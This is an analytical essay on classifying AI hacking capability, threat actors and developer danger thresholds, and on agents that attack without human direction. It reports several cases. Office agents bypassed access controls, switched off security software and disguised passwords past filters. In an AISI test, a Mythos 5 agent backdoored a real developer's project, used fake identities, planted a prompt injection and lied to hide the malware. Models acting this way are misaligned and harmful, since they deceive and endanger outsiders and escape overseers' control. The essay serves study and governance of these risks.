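In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which test skills such as web exploitation and cryptography, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A difference in planning would explain this, but AISI cautions that a stall may also mean the model lacked the technical skill for one particular step. AISI also has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The token limits differed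 too, at 2.5 million for each narrow task and 100 million for each range attempt, so GLM-5.2 may instead make less use of extra computing.

Irregular's comparison of two OpenAI models shows a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most single-skill challenges and matched GPT-6 Astra on evasion, but it averaged 27% on the long scenarios, compared with Astra's 59%, and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. From the single-skill scores alone, the two models would have looked much closer.

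Planning probably explains only part of that difference. Several single-skill scores were at or near 100%, so those tests couldn't show how much better Astra had become. On harder problems involving real software and hardware, Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Zero Energy had no planted route, so an agent better at finding unknown flaws would have had an advantage there even if it planned no better.

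A long attack can also fail even if the agent plans well, because small chances of failure at each step add up. Suppose an agent has a 96.3% chance of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing is 0.963³², or about 30%, which matches the earlier Mythos Preview's three successes in ten. Raising the chance at each step to 98.4% doubles the chance of finishing to about 60%, which matches the newer version's six in ten. A small improvement in technical reliability could therefore look like a large improvement in planning.

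Real agents can try again after a failure, and Irregular counts noticing and recovering from mistakes as part of orchestration. To measure planning more directly, testers could test an agent on each step separately, starting each time from a correct position, and multiply the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole attack. An agent that finished less often than predicted would probably be losing track of the operation or making poor choices between steps, while one that finished more often would probably be good at recovering. *CyScenarioBench* already has separate levels for single tasks, sequences and whole campaigns, which would suit this comparison.

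Until testers publish results of that kind, planning should be a separate category in a skill taxonomy, with a note that the evidence comes mainly from tests that mix it with other skills. Leaving it out because it is general would hide one of the most likely reasons two models with similar technical scores perform so differently in a long attack.

### Skills an agent uses unasked

A skill taxonomy covers capability but not propensity, so even a complete set of skill scores wouldn't show what an agent does unasked. Supply-chain operations, for example, are one of Irregular's domains. If a tester asks an agent to tamper with a supplier's software in a simulation and it succeeds, the tester can record the domain and the skills it used. The same labels would have applied to the unsanctioned supply-chain attacks that AISI found GPT-6 Astra carrying out in simulations.

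The July 2026 incident at AISI also began as a test of skill. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models, when agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI could not have learned this from the number of runs in which an agent reached its assigned target.

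## Classifying by attacker and by danger threshold

How much an agent adds to the harm an attacker can do depends on the skills the attacker already has. A spy agency may already employ people who can find unknown flaws in software, while a gang of fraudsters may have nobody who can. A list of the agent's skills doesn't show this difference, so AI developers write threat models, which describe the attackers they are worried about, and set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

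### Describing the attacker

Threat models usually cover an attacker's skill, resources, intent and access. Skill and resources limit what the attacker could do without AI. Intent affects the choice of target, since a blackmailer needs a victim who can pay and a saboteur doesn't. Access includes the AI models the attacker can get and any access to the target they already have, such as through a job there.

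Some analysts combine an attacker's skill, time and resources into a single level. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five levels, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber organisations. Its second level is one professional working for a few weeks with personal equipment and up to $10,000. Such levels are quick to use but fit some attackers badly, such as a rich group with little skill.

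Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates the attributes so that an analyst can rate each one. Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't withdraw a model after release or watch how people use it, and so have to think about attackers beforehand. The matrix has six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
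|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs a private copy | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what is thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions | Has some expertise, can plan | Solves problems independently | Has mastered the field |
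| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a small cluster | A few people, informal leader | Defined roles | Central command | Lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted access | Self-controlled, purpose-built | Large-scale facilities | None |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
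| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

"Technical sophistication" means skill with AI models, while "prior domain knowledge" means skill at the harmful activity, here hacking. A profile has one tier from each row, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a criminal group of five people who want quick money. Its profile is S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2. The group can build tools around a model and has at least $50,000, but it knows only the basic concepts of hacking and wants to finish within a week. AI would help this group most by filling gaps in its knowledge. Zhang therefore recommends testing, over several connected sessions, whether a model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise an attack needs.

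A profile can also show that a test's budget is too small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so even $50,000 would pay for almost 300 runs. A tester who stops after ten attempts has made far fewer than these criminals could. Zhang also suggests helping the model with steps the attacker could already do, because a failure there would otherwise hide how useful the model is on later steps.

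The example also suggests that two analysts would often fill in the matrix differently. Zhang describes the group's fluency with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of tier S2, but the profile lists S3. The profile also lists I3, which requires infrastructure that the group controls, but the group rents its infrastructure, and Zhang's definitions put commercially available computing in I1. Zhang judged the taxonomy against a published checklist of qualities such as conciseness, which doesn't test whether different people would choose the same tiers.

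The matrix omits intent because Zhang chose attributes that measure an attacker's capacity. Saboteurs who wanted to shut down a hospital could have the same profile as the five criminals. Omitting intent may be acceptable when deciding how hard to push a model in a test, but it is a serious gap when estimating harm. A profile showing high capacity also doesn't necessarily indicate high danger, since skill was only weakly related to risk among the accounts Anthropic banned.

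Even an imperfect matrix would improve on many current policies. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that five described no attacker in connection with hacking. Magic's policy had the most specific description, of a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled" without defining them.

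### Two shared thresholds

Most developers use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more informative than the amount of computing used in training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, hacking thresholds are mostly variations on two abilities: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human intervention.

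The first threshold is about uplift, so the result depends on the choice of attacker. A model might greatly help Magic's undergraduate but do little for a professional. The second threshold describes only the agent, though an agent that crosses it will usually cross the first too if novices can get access to the agent.

The table shortens the wording used by five companies. OpenAI's definition of Critical is current, since the company repeated it in September 2026. The other companies' wording comes from an older table by the Forum.

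| Company and level | What the model can do | Does it presuppose a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Partly, since somebody has operations to scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No, though the second condition needs someone to set a goal |
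| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes for "enhance", no for "automate" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Break into a well-protected company network automatically, or find and exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them | No |
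| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | In practice, yes |
| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Yes |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help with finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets | Yes |

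Some of these wordings have probably changed, since Anthropic and Meta both issued new policies in April 2026. Zhang found no description of a cyberattacker in Anthropic's new policy, and quotes Meta's as referring to what would take human expert teams at least a month to find. Meta's phrase uses people to measure difficulty, so it doesn't presuppose that the attacker is a person. Microsoft's wording still matched the policy it had in force that April, which dates from February 2025. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 mentions "well-resourced state actors" in connection with hacking.

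A model that is dangerous by itself can still meet a danger threshold defined for human attackers, because it would also help a low-skilled criminal. Whether the attacker is a human or the model matters more for choosing safeguards, since identity checks and account bans wouldn't contain an agent that attacks someone without being told to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the document that sets its High and Critical levels, defines cyber risk partly as lower barriers for "malicious actors". But the threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers harmful actions that the model starts itself, without a malicious user.

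### From passing a test to causing harm

Crossing a threshold is evidence of danger only if several other things are true. For a human attacker, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent passes the tests.
2. The tests represent a bottleneck, something that currently holds attackers back.
3. Some attackers face that bottleneck, can get the model and would use it.
4. Defenders don't adapt enough to cancel the attackers' gain.

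If all four premises are true, harm should rise. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Harm could also rise in other ways, so this figure measures only the strength of this argument, not the total danger.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), argued that the field had concentrated on the first premise. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A capability test identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. The test doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the tool or how much damage they will do.

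An agent that passes the tests may have done so partly from memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that.

OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results largely answer the objection for this skill.

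Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a counterexample to the assumption that the tests represent a bottleneck for attackers. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. The FBI recorded no notable increase in attacks in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An independent monitoring group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a free web-domain service.

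The tests may have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model that writes fluent, believable emails would be of little use to scammers.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence about agents, because writing an email is only a small part of an attack. An agent that completes every step from entry to theft removes any bottleneck among those steps, even if nobody knows which step was the bottleneck. The objection still applies to work that the tests leave out, such as laundering a ransom. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, in which case the increase would come later.

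**An attacker faces the bottleneck and can get the model.** Attackers don't always adopt a useful tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say attackers adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires less expertise or helps them avoid defences. AI-written phishing seemed to offer all four benefits, yet few attackers appeared to use it. They also cite "adversarial examples", which are images altered slightly to fool a recognition system. More than 7,700 papers discuss them, but in early 2025 there was no documented case of a criminal using the mathematically optimised kind to cause harm, and real attackers used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

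The premise also requires that the same person both needs the model and can get it. A state agency may be able to get a powerful model but have little need for it, while a novice who needs it can't get past the developer's checks.

Part of this objection no longer holds because attackers have since adopted agents, as Anthropic's banned accounts and the 2025 spying campaign show. Restrictions on access are a better reason for doubt, but they may not last if open models catch up during 2027, as a UK security official expects.

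Defenders use the same models as attackers, so the premise that defenders do not adapt is false as it stands. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. If defenders get a model first, its hacking ability could make attacks harder.

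The fourth premise has to be about speed. A proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and organisations install it, and an attacker may need only one machine without the update. Restrictions meant for attackers can also slow defenders. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work because OpenAI tightened their limits. Tests of hacking ability don't measure any of this, so the premise needs separate evidence, such as how long organisations take to install fixes.

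Even if harm rises, the increase may be small. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judge the size of the increase by who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers. They applied this method to criminals who ask a chatbot for technical help. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk moderate. However, none of their 100 test questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines, and a chatbot that answers questions is much less useful to a criminal than an agent that does the work. Their conclusion is therefore out of date, but their criticism of tests that measure only capability still holds.

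### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating required

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model two days later.

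A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions in the table. OpenAI's summary of its decision closely follows the first condition, which covers developing exploits for unknown flaws. The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. Security experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

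Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

This is strong evidence that the model can work without human guidance, although people had to notice the missing defences and set the second task. The evidence for "many" hardened systems is weaker. OpenAI names two kinds of target in its own expert tests. Irregular also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right if Irregular's standard for "fully hardened" is stricter than OpenAI's for "hardened".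 The Frontier Model Forum had already warned that companies don't agree on what counts as good protection.

OpenAI didn't publish a score that would make a model Critical for hacking. For biology, it compared several results with numerical guides, such as the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach. It judged the hacking evidence as a whole, so outsiders can't check that decision in the same way. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does separate the tests that inform the Critical rating from those included only as extra information.

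The evidence for the second condition, a novel attack from start to finish, was weaker in September, when Astra had mixed results on Irregular's long scenarios. AISI's later range results are much stronger evidence, although the ranges had no active defenders. The rating was a reasonable precaution, because waiting for certainty would have meant developing a possibly Critical model with weaker safeguards.

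The rating supports the first premise of the argument from tests to harm. It partly supports the second, since most attackers find it hard to discover unknown flaws in well-protected software. The support is only partial because many attackers can use a stolen password instead.

OpenAI's safeguards were meant to make the third premise false. With its ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can keep trying, so the share who are stopped may be lower than the refusal rate. Still, a model rated Critical can be released without adding much harm, and OpenAI concluded that this was true of Astra.

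Harm that the model starts itself requires only an agent with the ability, a reason in its training or task to misuse that ability, and a failure of containment, so it doesn't depend on the third premise. This second route to harm explains why OpenAI restricted Astra before any customer could use it. Shortly before the rating, agents built on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stricter isolation, and monitoring of every Astra run that used tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches.

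OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, the highest level on its scale, so the rating can't show how much the models differ. On a test using browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae. No model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. A new version could separate these models by stating how well protected a target must be and how often an attack must succeed.

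## The assumption that a human operator directs the attack

Most schemes for classifying attacks assume that a person is behind each one and categorize it by that person's intent. The same break-in is espionage if the person wants secrets and extortion if they want a ransom. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators already struggle, and will struggle more with agents that work continuously and at scale.

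The assumption that a human operator directs the attack combines a claim about intent, that a person wanted the harm, with a claim about execution, that a person chose the steps leading to it. With human attackers the two nearly always go together, since a burglar who wants to steal also chooses how to break in. With AI agents, one can be true without the other, and in some recent cases neither was true.

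### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a China-linked group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to spy on organisations around the world. The campaign stood out for its use of an agent rather than for the number of techniques it used. According to The Blaze, the roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and not every attempt succeeded.

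People chose the targets and built the scaffold. They also decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions, including looking for weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting through what it found. It sometimes overstated its results, so the spies had to check them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

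The percentage depends on how work is counted, because an agent that makes ten small tool calls where a person would run one command appears to have done more. It also measures labour, not control. The leader of a burglary gang may never enter the house and still bear much of the responsibility for the burglary.

The claim about intent holds in this case because the spies wanted the secrets and hid that aim from the agent. The Blaze reports that they told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The campaign is therefore misuse, no matter how little of the work the spies did themselves.

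The assumption that a human carries out each step does not hold, so an investigator can infer less from an attack. Someone who approved a break-in may never have known which files the agent opened, so intent can be attributed to the campaign as a whole but can't safely be inferred from each step. The quality of an attack also reveals less about the attacker. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist using stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state spy, who all sustained campaigns against multiple victims. An investigator who saw only the intrusions could easily mistake the hacktivist for an intelligence service.

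### Office agents that broke in

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes agents that took offensive actions while doing office work. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, with real servers and applications. It then gave routine jobs to agents running on publicly available models. The agents' standing instructions didn't mention security.

| Agents' job | What a person asked for | What blocked the agents | What the agents did |
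|---|---|---|---|
| Researching company documents | The date the chief executive would step down and the successor's name, which were in a restricted report | The document system refused access | Found a flaw in the system and gave themselves an administrator's access |
| Storing backup files | A download that was secretly malware | Security software stopped the download | Found an administrator's password and switched the software off |
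| Writing social media posts | A post containing login details | A filter for company secrets rejected the post | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it |

Only the research job tests the claim about intent. In the other two, a malicious person wanted the malware put on the server or the password made public. Irregular correctly stresses that nobody told the agents to defeat the security controls, but they did it to bring about what the malicious person wanted. As in the spying campaign, the agents worked out how to achieve a person's goal. The main difference is that these agents belonged to the victim.

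In the research job, nobody wanted a break-in. An employee asked a question, and a "lead" agent passed it to an "analyst" agent. The analyst reported that only administrators could open the document, and apologised. But the lead's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have analysts work creatively around obstacles. The lead replied with increasingly extreme demands. In various runs, it claimed that the board was furious and ordered the analyst to use every exploit. The analyst then broke in and returned the answer.

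An investigator who read only the analyst's log would find a plain order to attack, conclude that a person had directed the break-in, and start looking for a culprit. But the order came from another agent, whose own instructions asked for persistence and never mentioned hacking. To establish who directed an action, the investigator has to trace each order back until it reaches a person or no earlier order can be found. Here the trace ends without reaching a person. The agents had also bypassed an access control, so a real case like this would be a control incident if the action was significant.

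Irregular identified four factors that seemed to contribute, though a case need not involve all of them:

- **Unrestricted tools**, such as the ability to run any command.
- **Motivating instructions**, such as telling an agent that a task is urgent or that it should find a way past errors.
- **Obstacles and cues**, such as a refusal page that mentions security flaws.
- **Feedback between agents**, where one won't accept failure and the other can't proceed.

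The people who design and deploy agents control most of these, so the experiments are also evidence of poor design. An administrator's password was in a file that the backup agent could read. Irregular itself called this a common bad practice, so its description of MegaCorp as having done everything right by conventional standards is too favorable. A company also takes an obvious risk when it tells software that can run unrestricted commands never to accept a refusal.

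The experiments show that this behaviour can happen, but not how often. Irregular gave no success rates and didn't name the models. In the backup job, the agent was likely to stop when the security software blocked it, and in most runs of the social media job, the agents refused. Irregular also cites two cases from outside its experiments. In one, from February 2026 and sourced to a Reddit post, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was blocked by a password requirement and found another way to get full control of the machine.

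### The UK institute's incident

In AISI's incident, people had asked for an attack, but only on a practice network. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July 2026, using seven models in 122 runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic supplies for cybersecurity work, accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

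Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent that had been working for about 34 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match one of its keywords. Another coincidence led it to a second developer. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into one developer's software, wait for a machine in the range to install it, and take over that machine, but no machine in the range was going to install the software.

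The agent submitted a genuine bug fix with hidden malware on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created false identities to press for approval, including one that posed as an independent reviewer. It sent deceptive messages to both developers and planted a prompt injection for other people's coding agents. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier submission to make it look harmless. The developer refused the change.

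AISI found no resulting harm, but the attack did reach someone outside the test. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows that this person ran the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside internet services and used them to make its attack tools reachable from the public internet. Its intended target was still a machine in the range, but it exceeded its scope by using kinds of action that AISI had not authorised.

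iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent published the login details of an account it had created so that other agents on the same exercise could use the account, and later left instructions for working together. According to AISI, later agents found and used this material.

These later agents are hard to classify by who directed them, because they followed instructions written by the first agent, not by their operator or an outside attacker. An analyst could call the first agent an "adversarial source", which would make the later actions instructed and remove them from the count of control incidents. That would be strange, since the chain began when an agent exceeded its limits in a test run by the same operator. It makes more sense to trace the instructions to their origin, as with the lead agent's orders at MegaCorp, and to treat the later actions as undirected too, because no person gave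 the instructions.

### Why the agents did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their task. It named several conditions that contributed:

- The task was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope.
- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.
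- It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, after the attack had begun, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.
- It had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or deceiving people.

The mistaken prompts can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The lack of a prohibition on doing so could matter more. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such a prohibition.

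In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much it would have helped to give the agent better information. They cut off the record of the most serious run just before the agent submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work that the agent relied on. The original summary had misleadingly called the developer a "persona", so they replaced such wording and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no damage, or asked it directly about the attack.

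After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking when it continued the task, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Adding a prohibition stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, whereas the facts alone had stopped none, so its absence mattered a great deal. The test may understate the effect of a prohibition, because an operator would normally put one in the agent's main instructions, not in a summary of its past work. It would also apply from the start, whereas the agent in these replays had already spent hours on its plan. Still, the prohibition failed to stop three attacks, so an operator could not have relied on it completely.

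The model also mattered. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in from 0% of runs (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) to 60% (Mythos 5). The set-up was the same for each model, so a careless set-up can't explain the difference.

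The low scores are harder to interpret. Newer Anthropic models often recognised that the scenarios were testing their behaviour, which may be why they held back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, as Mythos 5 did when it failed to finish an attack. A model that stops because it can't open an account might continue on a network where it can. For such models, the operator's security controls prevent much of the misuse that the model's own good behaviour should prevent.

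### The case for "negligent operator"

One response to these cases is that a taxonomy can keep the old assumption and needs only to add a category for negligent operators, those who failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. On this view, the operator is still responsible, even if they didn't want the harm, because they chose the model, wrote its instructions and connected it to the internet.

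AISI's incident fits this description fairly well. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets with their filters off. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that safeguards were disabled and that the agents had no explicit limits on what they could do online, both of which were the institute's choices.

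There is also an ethical reason to focus on the operator. An operator can apologise, compensate a victim and change its procedures, while an agent can't do any of these in a way that would satisfy the victim. A category for undirected action might give careless companies an excuse, since they could say that nobody directed the attack and do nothing more.

It is not obvious that AISI was negligent. AISI said that its configuration was common practice among evaluators and that it had not expected behaviour of this extent and severity. Irregular had published its MegaCorp results four months earlier, so AISI could have foreseen that an agent might attack a target nobody had given it. It is harder to argue that AISI should have foreseen false identities and a sustained effort to deceive a stranger. Willison wrote after the event, when OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed their own incidents.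 An evaluator that used the same set-up today would have a much weaker defence.

This illustrates a problem with using negligence as the category. The standard of reasonable care changes as people learn more, so the same action by the same agent could receive different labels in July and December. An analyst would also have to make something close to a legal judgment before recording the case.

The category also covers cases with different causes. Suppose a clinic leaves a password in a public file and a thief's agent uses it to steal patient records. The clinic was negligent, but a person directed the theft. If the clinic's own agent finds the password and enters a supplier's network without being asked, the clinic may be negligent in the same way, but no person directed the intrusion. An analyst who labelled both cases "negligent operator" would leave out whether a person directed the attack,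 which is the fact that most affects what to do next.

Some cases would fit no label. An agent might find a way to attack an outsider even if the operator isolated the network, stated the limits clearly and monitored every run. The three attacks that continued after a written prohibition suggest that this is possible. If the operator took reasonable care, the label "negligent operator" would be false, and the analyst would have to classify the attack as misuse by nobody or blame the operator anyway.

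Part of the fault may also lie with the model's developer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that a software project's programmer must be part of the exercise because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, though many real programmers include one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated, and so allowed the attack to continue. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. But if they are right, an outside operator could not have seen or fixed the problem, and a category that mentions only the operator would draw attention away from it.

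### Incidents in Anthropic's own tests

Four similar incidents help show how far the operator's mistakes explain such behaviour, because Anthropic was both developer and operator. Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking exercises built by a partner company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

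In July 2026 Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly. It still thought the incidents would not have happened on properly isolated networks.

The models also responded differently to clearer evidence about their situation. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect,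 and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Nobody directed the attack in either case. The operator's failure to state the scope therefore explains Opus 4.7's behaviour well, but it explains Mythos 5's poorly. Clear instructions would prevent much of the behaviour seen in Opus 4.7, while preventing behaviour like Mythos 5's requires both changes to the model and a secure network.

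### A category for undirected action

These cases are a good reason to give undirected action its own category. The definition of a control incident already provides one, and it leaves open whether the operator was careless. The choice between that category and "negligent operator" is partly a false one, because the first concerns whether the operator directed the action and the second concerns whether the operator took enough care. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite whether or not they ordered it, but most people would still want to know if they did.

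Recording that nobody directed an attack does not excuse the operator, just as recording a fire as accidental does not excuse a landlord who ignored the wiring. An incident record should separately include what the operator did to prevent the attack, and perhaps what the developer knew about the model.

AISI drew a similar distinction after its incident, warning that harm may come from agents acting beyond their authorised scope as well as from people who deliberately misuse models. Its response treated both the open network and the model's behaviour as possible causes. AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in progress, added checks that tasks are solvable, and investigated the model's behaviour with Anthropic.

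Another way to keep the assumption is to treat the agent itself as the attacker. Irregular calls an agent that acts against its owner an "agentic threat actor", and Csernatoni and Pawlak write that agents can increasingly function as actors themselves. This view is sensible for a company planning its defences, which should expect an agent to use its access in unwelcome ways. It works less well for classification, because the category would then depend on what the agent intended.

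Nobody has a reliable way to establish what an agent believes. In AISI's incident, the Mythos 5 agent wrote at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but still seems to have treated the two developers as part of the exercise. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic revised its judgment of its own incidents in less than two months, and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. A label based on the agent's beliefs would have had to change with that judgment, while one based on who directed the action would not.

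### Finding the person responsible

Classifying an agent's action as undirected requires ruling out a human director, which is hard for anyone outside the organisation that ran the agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026 and gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people ran these accounts, an average of nearly 90 each, so a person may not know what one of their agents did. They argue that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when so few people run so many agents.

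Outsiders may have little evidence of whether a person directed an agent's actions, as in one case that didn't involve hacking. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm do you know where your AI agent is* describes an agent that published hostile posts about someone. After six days, a person claiming to be its operator came forward, denied having directed the posts, and supplied a copy of the agent's instructions, which were not obviously hostile. The denial may well be true, but a malicious operator could make the same denial and supply an edited copy, so the evidence can't show whether a person directed the harassment or the agent acted without direction.

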